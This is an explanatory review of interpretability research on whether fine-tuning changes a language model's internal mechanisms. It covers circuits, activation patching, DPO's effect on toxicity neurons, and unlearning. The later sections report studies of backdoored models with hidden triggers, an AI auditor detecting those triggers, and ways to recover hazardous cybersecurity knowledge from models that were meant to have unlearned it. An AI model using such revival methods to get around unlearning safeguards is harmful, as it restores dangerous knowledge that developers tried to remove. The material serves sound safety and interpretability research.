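# Whether fine-tuning changes a model's internal mechanisms or only its outputs: evidence from training aimed at specific components

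## What a change of mechanism is, and how it can be measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Most of its abilities come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text and becomes the base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on far less data, so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or gets better at mathematics. The effect of fine-tuning on the inside of the network is harder to establish than its effect on the answers, because quite different internal changes can produce the same change in answers. For example, if a model becomes better at reporting a fact from a long document, fine-tuning may have improved the parts that search the document, or the model may already have been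 finding the fact without stating it.

The difference matters in practice because, if fine-tuning has only hidden an ability, a little more training could bring it back. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of post-training (all training after pretraining), applies this point to safety training. In its experiments, two thousand examples were enough to change, in either direction, how the model read out what it already represented.

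In this literature, a mechanism is the set of components a model uses for a task, together with what each computes and how they connect. Fine-tuning changes the mechanism if it changes any of these.

### Heads, neurons, the residual stream and circuits

The models at issue are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. If $x_i$ is the stream that enters attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head, the stream leaves the layer as

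$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

An attention head uses one pair of weight matrices (query and key) to compute how much to attend to each earlier token, as a set of weights that sum to one. It uses the other pair (value and output) to compute what information from those tokens to write into the stream. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, sit between the attention layers and process each token separately. Each of their neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a vector to the stream in proportion to its response. A final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

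Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the logit of the right answer is roughly a sum of contributions, one per component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call such a contribution the component's direct effect. A component can also affect the logit indirectly, by changing the input to a later component.

A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. The model was given sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. If a text says that Mary and John went shopping and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The researchers traced the answer to 26 heads.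 Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a group called name mover heads attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. When the other heads were disabled, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

Heads and neurons are convenient units, but they may not be the right ones. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so describing one as "the head that does retrieval" is always something of a simplification.

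### What the training methods ask for

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, it raises the sum over the answer's tokens of $\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the log-probability of each token given the prompt and the answer tokens before it.

In a reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model writes its own answers and training makes the ones with high reward more likely. The reward may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check of the answer. The usual objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and a frozen reference copy. This penalty keeps the model's answers from drifting too far. The best solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward,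 and rescales the results to sum to 1. The ideal result is therefore a reweighting of answers that the reference model could already give. This solution specifies only the model's outputs, which a network could produce through any internal mechanism.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model or an RL loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers to a prompt $x$: a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. For either answer $y$, let

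$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference, normally the model as SFT left it. $\Delta(y)$ is the log-probability that the answer has gained since training began. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\big].$$

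The inner bracket subtracts the rejected answer's gain from the chosen answer's gain. The constant $\beta$ scales this difference, the logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs. Both gains start at 0, so the loss starts at $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and the chosen answer has gained 2 units of log-probability while the rejected one has lost 3, the difference is 5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, and the loss falls to about 0.47. The gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight that shrinks as the difference grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.38 in the example. The loss depends only on the difference between the gains, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely.

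LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way of storing the change to the weights, and it works with any of these objectives. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and train only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so that the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. In GPT-3, where each layer's query matrix is 12,288 by 12,288, a rank of 4 reduces the numbers trained per matrix from 151 million to about 98,000.

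None of these objectives mentions a head or a neuron. Each rewards outputs, and training takes whatever internal change gets there.

### Four things that fine-tuning might do

Fine-tuning might change only how strongly an ability is expressed. In that case, the model computes the answer as before, and training alters how it reads the question or whether the answer reaches the output. The sign of this is that the answer can be recovered from inside a model that fails to give it. *Represented but misread* reports that a hybrid of the first eight layers of the base version of Apertus, an open model, and all the upper layers of its fine-tuned version discriminated better than either version alone. Hybrids produce effects of their own, so this result is only suggestive.

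Fine-tuning might make the attention heads that already perform a task more effective without changing their roles. If so, the base model's circuit should still account for most of the behaviour after training, and inserting the fine-tuned heads' outputs into the base model should improve that model's performance. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) concluded this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* for a model that tracks which object is in which box.

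Fine-tuning might rewire a model's components or recruit others. The model still performs the same operations, but different heads carry them out, or a head takes its input from a new source. The base model's circuit then no longer fully accounts for the fine-tuned model's behavior, and removing a head that was idle before training now hurts performance. This kind of change differs from strengthening only in degree. If training doubles the number of heads that do the same job, either label seems defensible.

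The last possibility is a new computation, in which the model gets the answer from a different intermediate quantity. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a clear example by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence in the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components. To show that fine-tuning has produced such a switch, an experimenter would need to change each quantity inside the model and find that the answer follows the new one but no longer follows the old one. The experimenter would also need evidence that the base model lacked the new computation, and failing to find it there is weak evidence.

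### Removing a component, and why others make up for it

Ablation means removing a component's output and recording what the model then does worse. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, since zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average value. They instead replaced the output with its mean over comparable sentences, which removes the information that differs between sentences, such as which name appears, while keeping what they share, such as the presence of a name. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on some other text.

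If ablating a component harms performance, the model was relying on it, but the component may still do nothing specific to the task, because removing random parts of a network also harms performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in a one-billion-parameter model with only 272 components. On a multiple-choice task, removing a circuit found among the top 30% of components cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while removing the same number of random components cut it to 38–63%. For a smaller circuit, found among the top 10%, removing random components did as much damage as removing the circuit.

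The opposite error is worse for questions about fine-tuning. Ablating a component can do almost no harm even when the model was relying heavily on it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the model's preference for the right name dropped by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little of the copying took over. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), who named the phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect*, then found it in models trained without dropout.

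Rushing and Nanda calculate repair by taking a head's direct effect on the logit of the right token and subtracting the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If the head directly adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Some of this repair needs no backup head. Before the last step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head that pushed in the same direction as the rest makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the repair. Another part comes from heads that suppress a name in proportion to how strongly earlier heads promote it, so ablating an earlier head also weakens the suppression. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in the Mary-and-John task to two such heads.

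When a head is ablated, later parts of the model compensate for some of the loss on average, but the amount varies widely from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensate, and the model does better without the head. The drop in performance after an ablation is therefore a poor measure of how much the head contributes. Comparing this drop before and after fine-tuning is harder still, because fine-tuning can change the compensation as well as the head.

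### Swapping activations

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had in another run. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, runs it normally on the second, then runs it on the second again with one activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark it is. The test doesn't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. This makes patching more precise than ablation, but it also makes every result specific to the pair of prompts.

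The direction of the swap matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Putting activations from a working run into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether the working run's activations are necessary for it. Suppose a component C needs both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone works and corrupting A alone does nothing. An experiment in one direction would therefore miss A in one of these cases. Path patching, a variant, limits the swap's effect to one later component, so it tests the connection between the two components.

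Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit differences to accuracy. Many components each contribute a little, and accuracy changes only when a contribution switches an answer between right and wrong.

Patching between models means running the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, then replacing a component's activation in one model with the same component's activation from the other. This is the most direct test of what training changed. It works only if the two models still represent information in compatible ways, which is plausible when one was trained from the other.

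Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, turned this into a test of whether a change in the late layers stands on its own. Cut both models at the same depth and join early layers $U$ from either model to late layers $L$ from either, which makes four combinations. Let $Y(U, L)$ be the margin by which a combination prefers the fine-tuned model's token to the comparison token. With $B$ for base and $D$ for its fine-tuned descendant, the quantity of interest is

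$$C = [Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)] - [Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)].$$

If $C$ is near zero, the fine-tuned model's late layers work about as well after the base model's early layers as after its own. This was true of OpenMath2, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits after the base model's early layers and 3.28 after its own.

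Zhou then trained pairs of LoRA models on identical answers in four formats. One model of each pair received the format request in ordinary words, the other as a made-up code such as "::DAX::". Both put 99.8–100% of their answers in the right format, and their weight updates were nearly the same size. Yet $C$ was higher for the code-trained model in all six pairs of runs. The average gap was 5.56 logits in the pairs built from Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in those built from Llama-3.1-8B. This difference could not be detected from the answers or the size of the updates, though it is perhaps unsurprising that the early layers are involved in decoding a new code. The finding is about the difference between the two kinds of training; in two of the three code-trained Llama runs, $C$ itself was still below zero.

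### Overlap, scores, probes and weights

One way to look for a change of mechanism is to extract a circuit before training and another afterwards, then measure their overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Low overlap often does not mean that the mechanism has changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions under the same conditions gave different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces part of this instability to importance scores that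 vary from input to input, even when they are calculated exactly.

An overlap of 0.5 between the circuits of the base and fine-tuned models means little until one knows the overlap between two extractions from the base model alone. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gets such a baseline by drawing four samples from one dataset and comparing the resulting circuits in pairs. Overlap also falls when a circuit shrinks. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that plain supervised fine-tuning with LoRA roughly halved the size of the circuits it extracted. A circuit that lost half its connections and gained none would have a Jaccard index of 0.5 with its former self, so the index can suggest heavy turnover when the circuit has only shrunk. A better check is transfer, which means running the old circuit in the new model and measuring how much of the behaviour it still produces.

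Component scores describe what a single head does. The simplest is the share of its attention that the head gives to the token that holds the answer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use such scores to define induction heads. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Retrieval heads, which copy facts out of a long text, have their own score. Scores take little compute, and researchers can use them to follow one head through every stage of training. They cannot show that the model uses the head's output, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns on their own have often misled researchers.

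A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. If training changes the model's answers but a probe works equally well before and after, that fits the idea that only expression has changed. This evidence is only correlational, because activations can carry information that no later component uses. Sharkey and colleagues would therefore treat a probe as a source of hypotheses to test with patching.

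The size of the weight change is the easiest thing to measure but the hardest to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in one model, PRIME, RL training never updated 72% of the weights and consistently updated 20%. Training only the changed subnetwork from the same starting point produced nearly the same model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) disputes this account. It counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation in its matrix, and by that rule no weights changed under either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The small subnetwork appears only with a much looser threshold. Even an accurate list of changed weights shows only where training acted, not what those weights now compute, and many small changes can add up to a large change in behaviour.

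### Aiming the training at a component

In ordinary fine-tuning, the experimenter looks for internal changes after training. Component-targeted training is a sharper test because the experimenter chooses the components first and tries to act on them, and so can predict where the change should be. There are three ways to target components.

The first method targets components through the training data. It keeps an ordinary loss but uses examples in which the chosen components make the difference between a good answer and a bad one. For example, a developer might take the rejected answers for DPO from a copy of the model with certain heads removed. This only encourages a change in those heads, because training can produce the preferred answers by other means.

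A second way to target a component is to add a loss term for something inside the model, for example $\lambda(1 - a)$, where $a$ is the attention a chosen head gives to the right token and $\lambda$ weights the term. Successful training will raise $a$, so a rise shows only that the optimizer worked, not whether the rest of the model uses the extra attention. The rise can also come from changes in earlier layers, unless the experimenter freezes them.

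The third route is to freeze all weights except those in the selected components. LoRA makes this easy because it can be applied to any subset of weight matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention weights and left the feed-forward layers frozen. Freezing controls which weights change, but frozen components downstream may still respond differently because their inputs have changed. All three routes need to be compared with an equal amount of training aimed at randomly chosen components of the same kind and number.

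### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical model answers questions about long documents, and one of its attention heads tends to attend to the token holding the answer. Training raises the head's attention to that token from 0.4 to 0.7, and accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Ablating the head lowers accuracy by eight percentage points both before training (70% to 62%) and after it (80% to 72%).

The head now attends more to the right token, at least on these prompts. The fine-tuned model still leads by the full ten points when the head is removed from both models. These results suggest that the improvement lies elsewhere and that the extra attention is a side effect, but they don't establish it.

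If each unit of attention adds 2 logits to the right answer, the head's direct effect has grown from 0.8 to 1.4 logits. If later components compensate for 0.2 logits of the loss before training and 0.8 after it, ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 0.6 both times, although the head contributes nearly twice as much as it did. Even without compensation, the drop in accuracy can stay the same, because removing the head flips only those correct answers whose margin is smaller than the head's contribution. Before training, 8% of questions might have been answered correctly with a margin below 0.8. If margins generally widen during training, 8% might then have a margin below 1.4, so ablation would lower accuracy by eight percentage points both times.

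The head could also contribute less per unit of attention than before. If it now writes only 1.14 logits per unit, its total contribution is still about 0.8 logits (0.7 × 1.14), so nothing downstream has changed even though the score rose by three quarters.

Ablation is the wrong test here because it shows whether the model needs the head, rather than whether it needs the *change* in the head. A better experiment leaves the head in the fine-tuned model and resets its attention to the base model's pattern on the same prompt. If accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, six of the ten points gained in fine-tuning depended on the shift. If neither accuracy nor the logit difference changes, the shift probably had no effect. The reverse experiment gives the base model the new attention pattern. An improvement there would suggest that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, since the rest of the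 base model could already use the head's output. If the reset lowers performance but the transplant does not raise it, the extra attention works only together with something else that training changed, and the next components to examine are those that read from this head.

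## Synthetic tasks, toxicity and unlearning: when the old ability survives

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to remove an ability, such as producing abuse or answering questions about hacking. These cases are useful for studying mechanisms because researchers can use the base model to identify what to look for. In 2023 and 2024, researchers searched small models for abilities that had survived this kind of training. In November 2026, a study of individual neurons extended the search to methods designed specifically to delete knowledge.

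### Wrappers in small models

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, began with models whose abilities they had chosen themselves. In their definition, each input has a part $x_i$ that names the task and a part $x_d$ that holds the data. A model $M$ has the capability $f$ if, on every input that names the right task, a linear readout of some layer $l$ gives the correct result:

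$$\text{Read}_l(M(x)) = f(x_d).$$

A model can therefore have a capability that never shows in its answers. Fine-tuning may add a function $g$ that turns the old capability's result, $f(x_d)$, into a new answer, $g(f(x_d))$. The old capability is strongly relevant if these answers are correct across the whole new task, and weakly relevant if they are correct only on the fine-tuning examples. For example, spotting negative words is only weakly relevant to continuing a film review in the right tone, because a phrase like "not bad" contains a negative word but is praise.

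In the main task, the pretrained model counted the a's in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned it to count the b's instead. They planted a cue in all, some or none of the fine-tuning strings. In strings with the cue, the b's outnumbered the a's by a fixed amount. If that amount was one, a model could score well by counting the a's as before and adding one.

They built some of the models with Tracr, a library that compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, so the original mechanism is known exactly. The others were small transformers they trained on strings from a formal grammar, with tokens at the start to name the task and the letter. With these, they could also vary the share of counting questions in pretraining that were about b, from 0.1% to 30%. The fine-tuning learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate.

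When pretraining had rarely included questions about b, the fine-tuned models counted b's correctly only in strings where the cue held. They also quickly got worse at counting a's, especially when the cue was common in the fine-tuning data. Such a model's answers alone suggest that it has lost the ability to count a's and only partly learned to count b's.

The old skill mostly survived inside the network. Jain and colleagues first tried pruning, a search for the neurons whose removal most improved the fine-tuned model's counting of a's. At the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and reduced accuracy on b's. They interpret this to mean that those neurons had been converting the old count into the new answer. They call such a small addition a wrapper, and it often sits in the later half of the network. The result is persuasive because so few neurons had to be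 removed, since a search that can pick any neurons will tend to find some that help.

Linear probes also suggested that the old ability survived. The researchers trained a probe at each block to predict the number of a's from the residual stream. In most fine-tuned models, probe accuracy changed from block to block much as it did in the pretrained model, even though the fine-tuned models no longer reported that number. The compiled models, whose attention patterns are easy to read, still attended to the a's after gentle training to count b's.

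The paper introduces a method called reverse fine-tuning. The experimenter fine-tunes a pretrained model on a new task, then trains it on the old task again and counts the updates it needs to recover the old skill. If it recovers the skill much faster than a model that never had it can learn it, fine-tuning probably left most of the skill in place. In this paper, the comparison model had learned to count b's in pretraining and then had to learn to count a's.

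After 10,000 updates on b's, models that had seen b often in pretraining recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 updates. Models that had rarely seen b took about 3,000. The comparison model took about 4,500, and reached that skill only at the higher learning rate. The advantage is therefore large where the old capability was strongly relevant and fairly modest where it was weakly relevant. The wrapper is supposed to explain the weakly relevant case, and for that case the pruning result is better evidence than the speed of relearning.

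For a test closer to ordinary language, the researchers then trained small models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, to write stories with requested features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing twists, either by filtering twists out of the training stories or by combining the filter with further changes to the data. The control was a model pretrained on stories without twists.

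The fairest comparison is between models that started level. With one of the combined methods, 12% of stories still had a twist after suppression, the same share as for the control. The researchers then trained both to write twists:

| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 updates | 300 updates | 3,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
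| Suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models had a clear head start, but the control had caught up by 3,000 updates. These numbers are rough, because nearly all the shares in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples of stories. Under another method, the share of stories with twists went from 88% to 50% and back up to 75%. Filtering alone had suppressed rather little, leaving twists in 44% to 69% of stories.

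Fine-tuning did sometimes alter the old ability. In the compiled models, attention moved off the a's when the researchers used the higher learning rate and removed the cue. With the cue present, attention stayed on the a's even at the higher rate, presumably because counting them still helped. In the grammar models, the probe became less accurate when the researchers combined the higher rate with a weakly relevant capability. Jain and colleagues limit their claim to fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining, as most developers do. They cite the strengthened entity-tracking circuit reported by Prakash and colleagues as further support for this limited claim.

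### Toxicity in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines the question in natural language with DPO, a setting closer to chatbot training than counting letters is. The model is GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 feed-forward neurons each. Each neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is its fixed value vector and the activation $m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)$ depends on how well the incoming stream $x$ matches the neuron's key vector $k_i$.

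To find the neurons that promote toxicity, the researchers trained a probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly from the model's last-layer activations. They then took the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe and found that many of the tokens these vectors promote most are swear words and insults. The vectors do push the output towards toxicity, since subtracting just one of these vectors, taken from layer 19, from the last layer's residual stream lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke it.

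The DPO data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen answer was GPT-2's own continuation, and the rejected answer was one that the researchers steered towards toxicity with the same probe. DPO lowered the score to 0.208. Because the researchers used one probe both to steer the rejected answers and to choose which neurons to examine, the setup may favour finding an effect on those neurons.

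Almost nothing in the weights had moved. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier self, including the toxic value vectors. The activations of the toxic neurons had dropped, however. Lee and colleagues explain this by an offset, the difference between the streams of the two models on the same prompt:

$$\delta = x_{\text{DPO}} - x_{\text{GPT-2}}.$$

The offset moves the stream away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so the neurons stay quiet although they are intact.

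The offset arises even though most value vectors in the layers before a toxic neuron had changed in the direction opposite to $\delta$. This is possible because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.02 along $\delta$, the neuron adds an extra 0.002 in the direction of $\delta$. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, and these small contributions add up to a shift large enough to matter.

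The researchers then made seven of the toxic neurons much easier to trigger. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, close to its level before DPO, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This shows that the neurons had kept their effect. It is weaker evidence about how DPO had worked, because forcing toxic neurons to fire could make a model produce toxic text however its toxicity had been reduced.

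The DPO change also differs from the wrapper Jain and colleagues found, which was concentrated in a few late neurons. DPO made small changes throughout the network. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because DPO penalizes drift from the reference model, which discourages large local changes. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. They did not test this explanation by training a version without the penalty.

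### The neurons that nobody had called toxic

If DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, then reducing them directly in the original model should have about the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched a toxicity probe and set their activations to their average values after DPO. They scored the outputs with a different toxicity classifier from the one used in the 2024 GPT-2 study, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

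| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Original, 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the effect. Restricting the set to neurons whose most promoted tokens include a plainly toxic word left three in Gemma, and patching those explained 0.4% of the effect.

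The rest of the reduction in toxicity comes from slight shifts in activation across all the feed-forward neurons. After training, between 52% and 58% of them pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, and this small majority made the model less toxic overall. Among the neurons that reduced toxicity, those that write towards it had become less active, and those that write away from it had become more active. Yang and colleagues divide each kind by whether its activation was positive or negative before training, which gives four groups. The explanation based on toxic neurons covered only one of these, the toxic-writing neurons with positive activation. In Llama, patching that whole group lowered toxicity only to 0.488, while patching all four lowered it to 0.278.

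Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 (0.139) and Mistral (0.138), and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. It can exceed DPO because the four groups consist of the neurons that moved in the helpful direction, so patching them leaves out all the neurons that moved the other way. Patching also lowered text quality, measured by overlap with real Wikipedia continuations, in every model, while DPO had hardly lowered it. The experiment shows that the distributed shift is sufficient for the effect. It is weaker evidence that the four groups themselves are important, because any set of neurons chosen for pushing less towards toxicity should lower toxicity to some extent.

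Patching with averages reproduced most or all of DPO's effect when it covered the four groups. So although an average may hide the moments when a toxic neuron fires strongly, this can hardly explain why the toxic neurons contributed so little.

Yang and colleagues accept that the toxic value vectors survive, since the value vectors in their models also kept a cosine similarity of 0.99. They dispute the explanation for the politer answers. "Bypassed" suggests that the model avoids activating a few toxic neurons, but most of the effect comes from neurons that nobody would have picked out as toxic.

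A more recent account describes this thin, even shift geometrically. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, start from the last hidden state $h(x)$. For a single next token, the model's preference for $y^+$ over $y^-$ is

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = \langle h(x),\, e_{y^+} - e_{y^-} \rangle,$$

where $e_y$ is the output vector of token $y$. The quickest way to raise this preference is to move $h$ along $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$. That direction depends on the two tokens, so the identity alone does not imply a common direction for a whole dataset. With a further local approximation, which Jafari and colleagues take from Raina and colleagues (2025), DPO's effect becomes roughly $h_0(x) + \alpha d^\star$, with $d^\star$ nearly the same for every prompt. If that holds for toxicity, which *MetaSteer* does not test, it would fit both of the GPT-2 results. Training would need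 only a small push in one direction, and almost any neuron can supply a little of it.

### Comparing each neuron with its former self

These studies chose their neurons with a probe, so they could only find what the probe represented. Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program compare neurons without one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, first defend the neuron as a unit of analysis against the usual objection that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. They look at what a neuron adds when it fires as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

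Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. They chose models that researchers had deliberately given unwanted behaviours. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only when triggered. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour spreads to many others, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Fine-tuning had produced the new behaviours by reusing neurons that already had functions from pretraining. Of the possible changes of mechanism, this looks most like recruiting existing components for a new purpose. It does not rule out a new computation, since existing components can be combined to compute something new.

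凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two posts, describes an auditing experiment that gives indirect support. The experiment used 68 LoRA adapters, 58 of which contained a hidden behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, with no information about how they were trained. It identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it had only the outputs, in 61% when it could also push the model further in the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and in 75% when it also had readings of individual neurons. One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, but the auditor with neuron readings identified the behaviour correctly all three times.

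The auditor's extra 14 points suggest that descriptions of what neurons did in the base model still applied after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had given the neurons new meanings, those descriptions should have been of little use. LoRA's low-rank updates may themselves encourage the reuse of existing neurons, so the result might not hold for long training of all the weights.

### Unlearned models that still rank the right answer first

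Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove specific knowledge without affecting anything else. The second post applies the neuron comparison to 23 public models trained by various methods to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the unlearned models scored close to chance, which is about 25%.

Shone and Dunlap scored the same questions without the letters, by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Some of this could be skill at spotting plausible answers, which survives without the specific fact, but it is hard to see why that skill would disappear when the options have letters. The other nine models failed this test, which leaves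 open whether their knowledge was gone or only better hidden.

The methods seem to hide knowledge in two ways. Some work like a backdoor that scrambles the model's internal computation when it reads text about cybersecurity. The methods that score best on the ordinary test are of this kind. Others, including gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, block the answer close to the output. The correct answer seems to form partway through the layers and then get suppressed near the end. Training produced this suppression by amplifying neurons that are active on all text, typically by 3 to 50 times and in TAR by hundreds.

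Two interventions support this reading. In several of the models, returning a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In models trained with the unlearning methods K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the internal signal in one overall direction on cybersecurity questions. Cancelling that shift raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

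In 2024, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* reported similar scrambling. It found that RMU, a leading unlearning method at the time, mostly floods the residual stream with "junk" when the topic is hazardous. Removing the junk made the model coherent again and recovered much of the knowledge, but not all of it, so RMU may have done some real damage beyond adding the junk.

Knowledge can also be recovered without access to the model's internals. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study in which models that passed standard tests of forgetting did worse when researchers changed the questions and prompted strategically. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests, but this is a maximum and doesn't indicate the typical rate. Models that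 reason before they answer may be especially likely to reveal the knowledge. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) cites Sun et al. (2025) and Yoon et al. (2025) as evidence that traces of it can remain in the intermediate reasoning even when the final answer doesn't reveal it.

### What a cheap revival proves

The ease of undoing training doesn't prove that the training left the mechanism unchanged, partly because the methods for reviving the old ability differ in what they add to the model.

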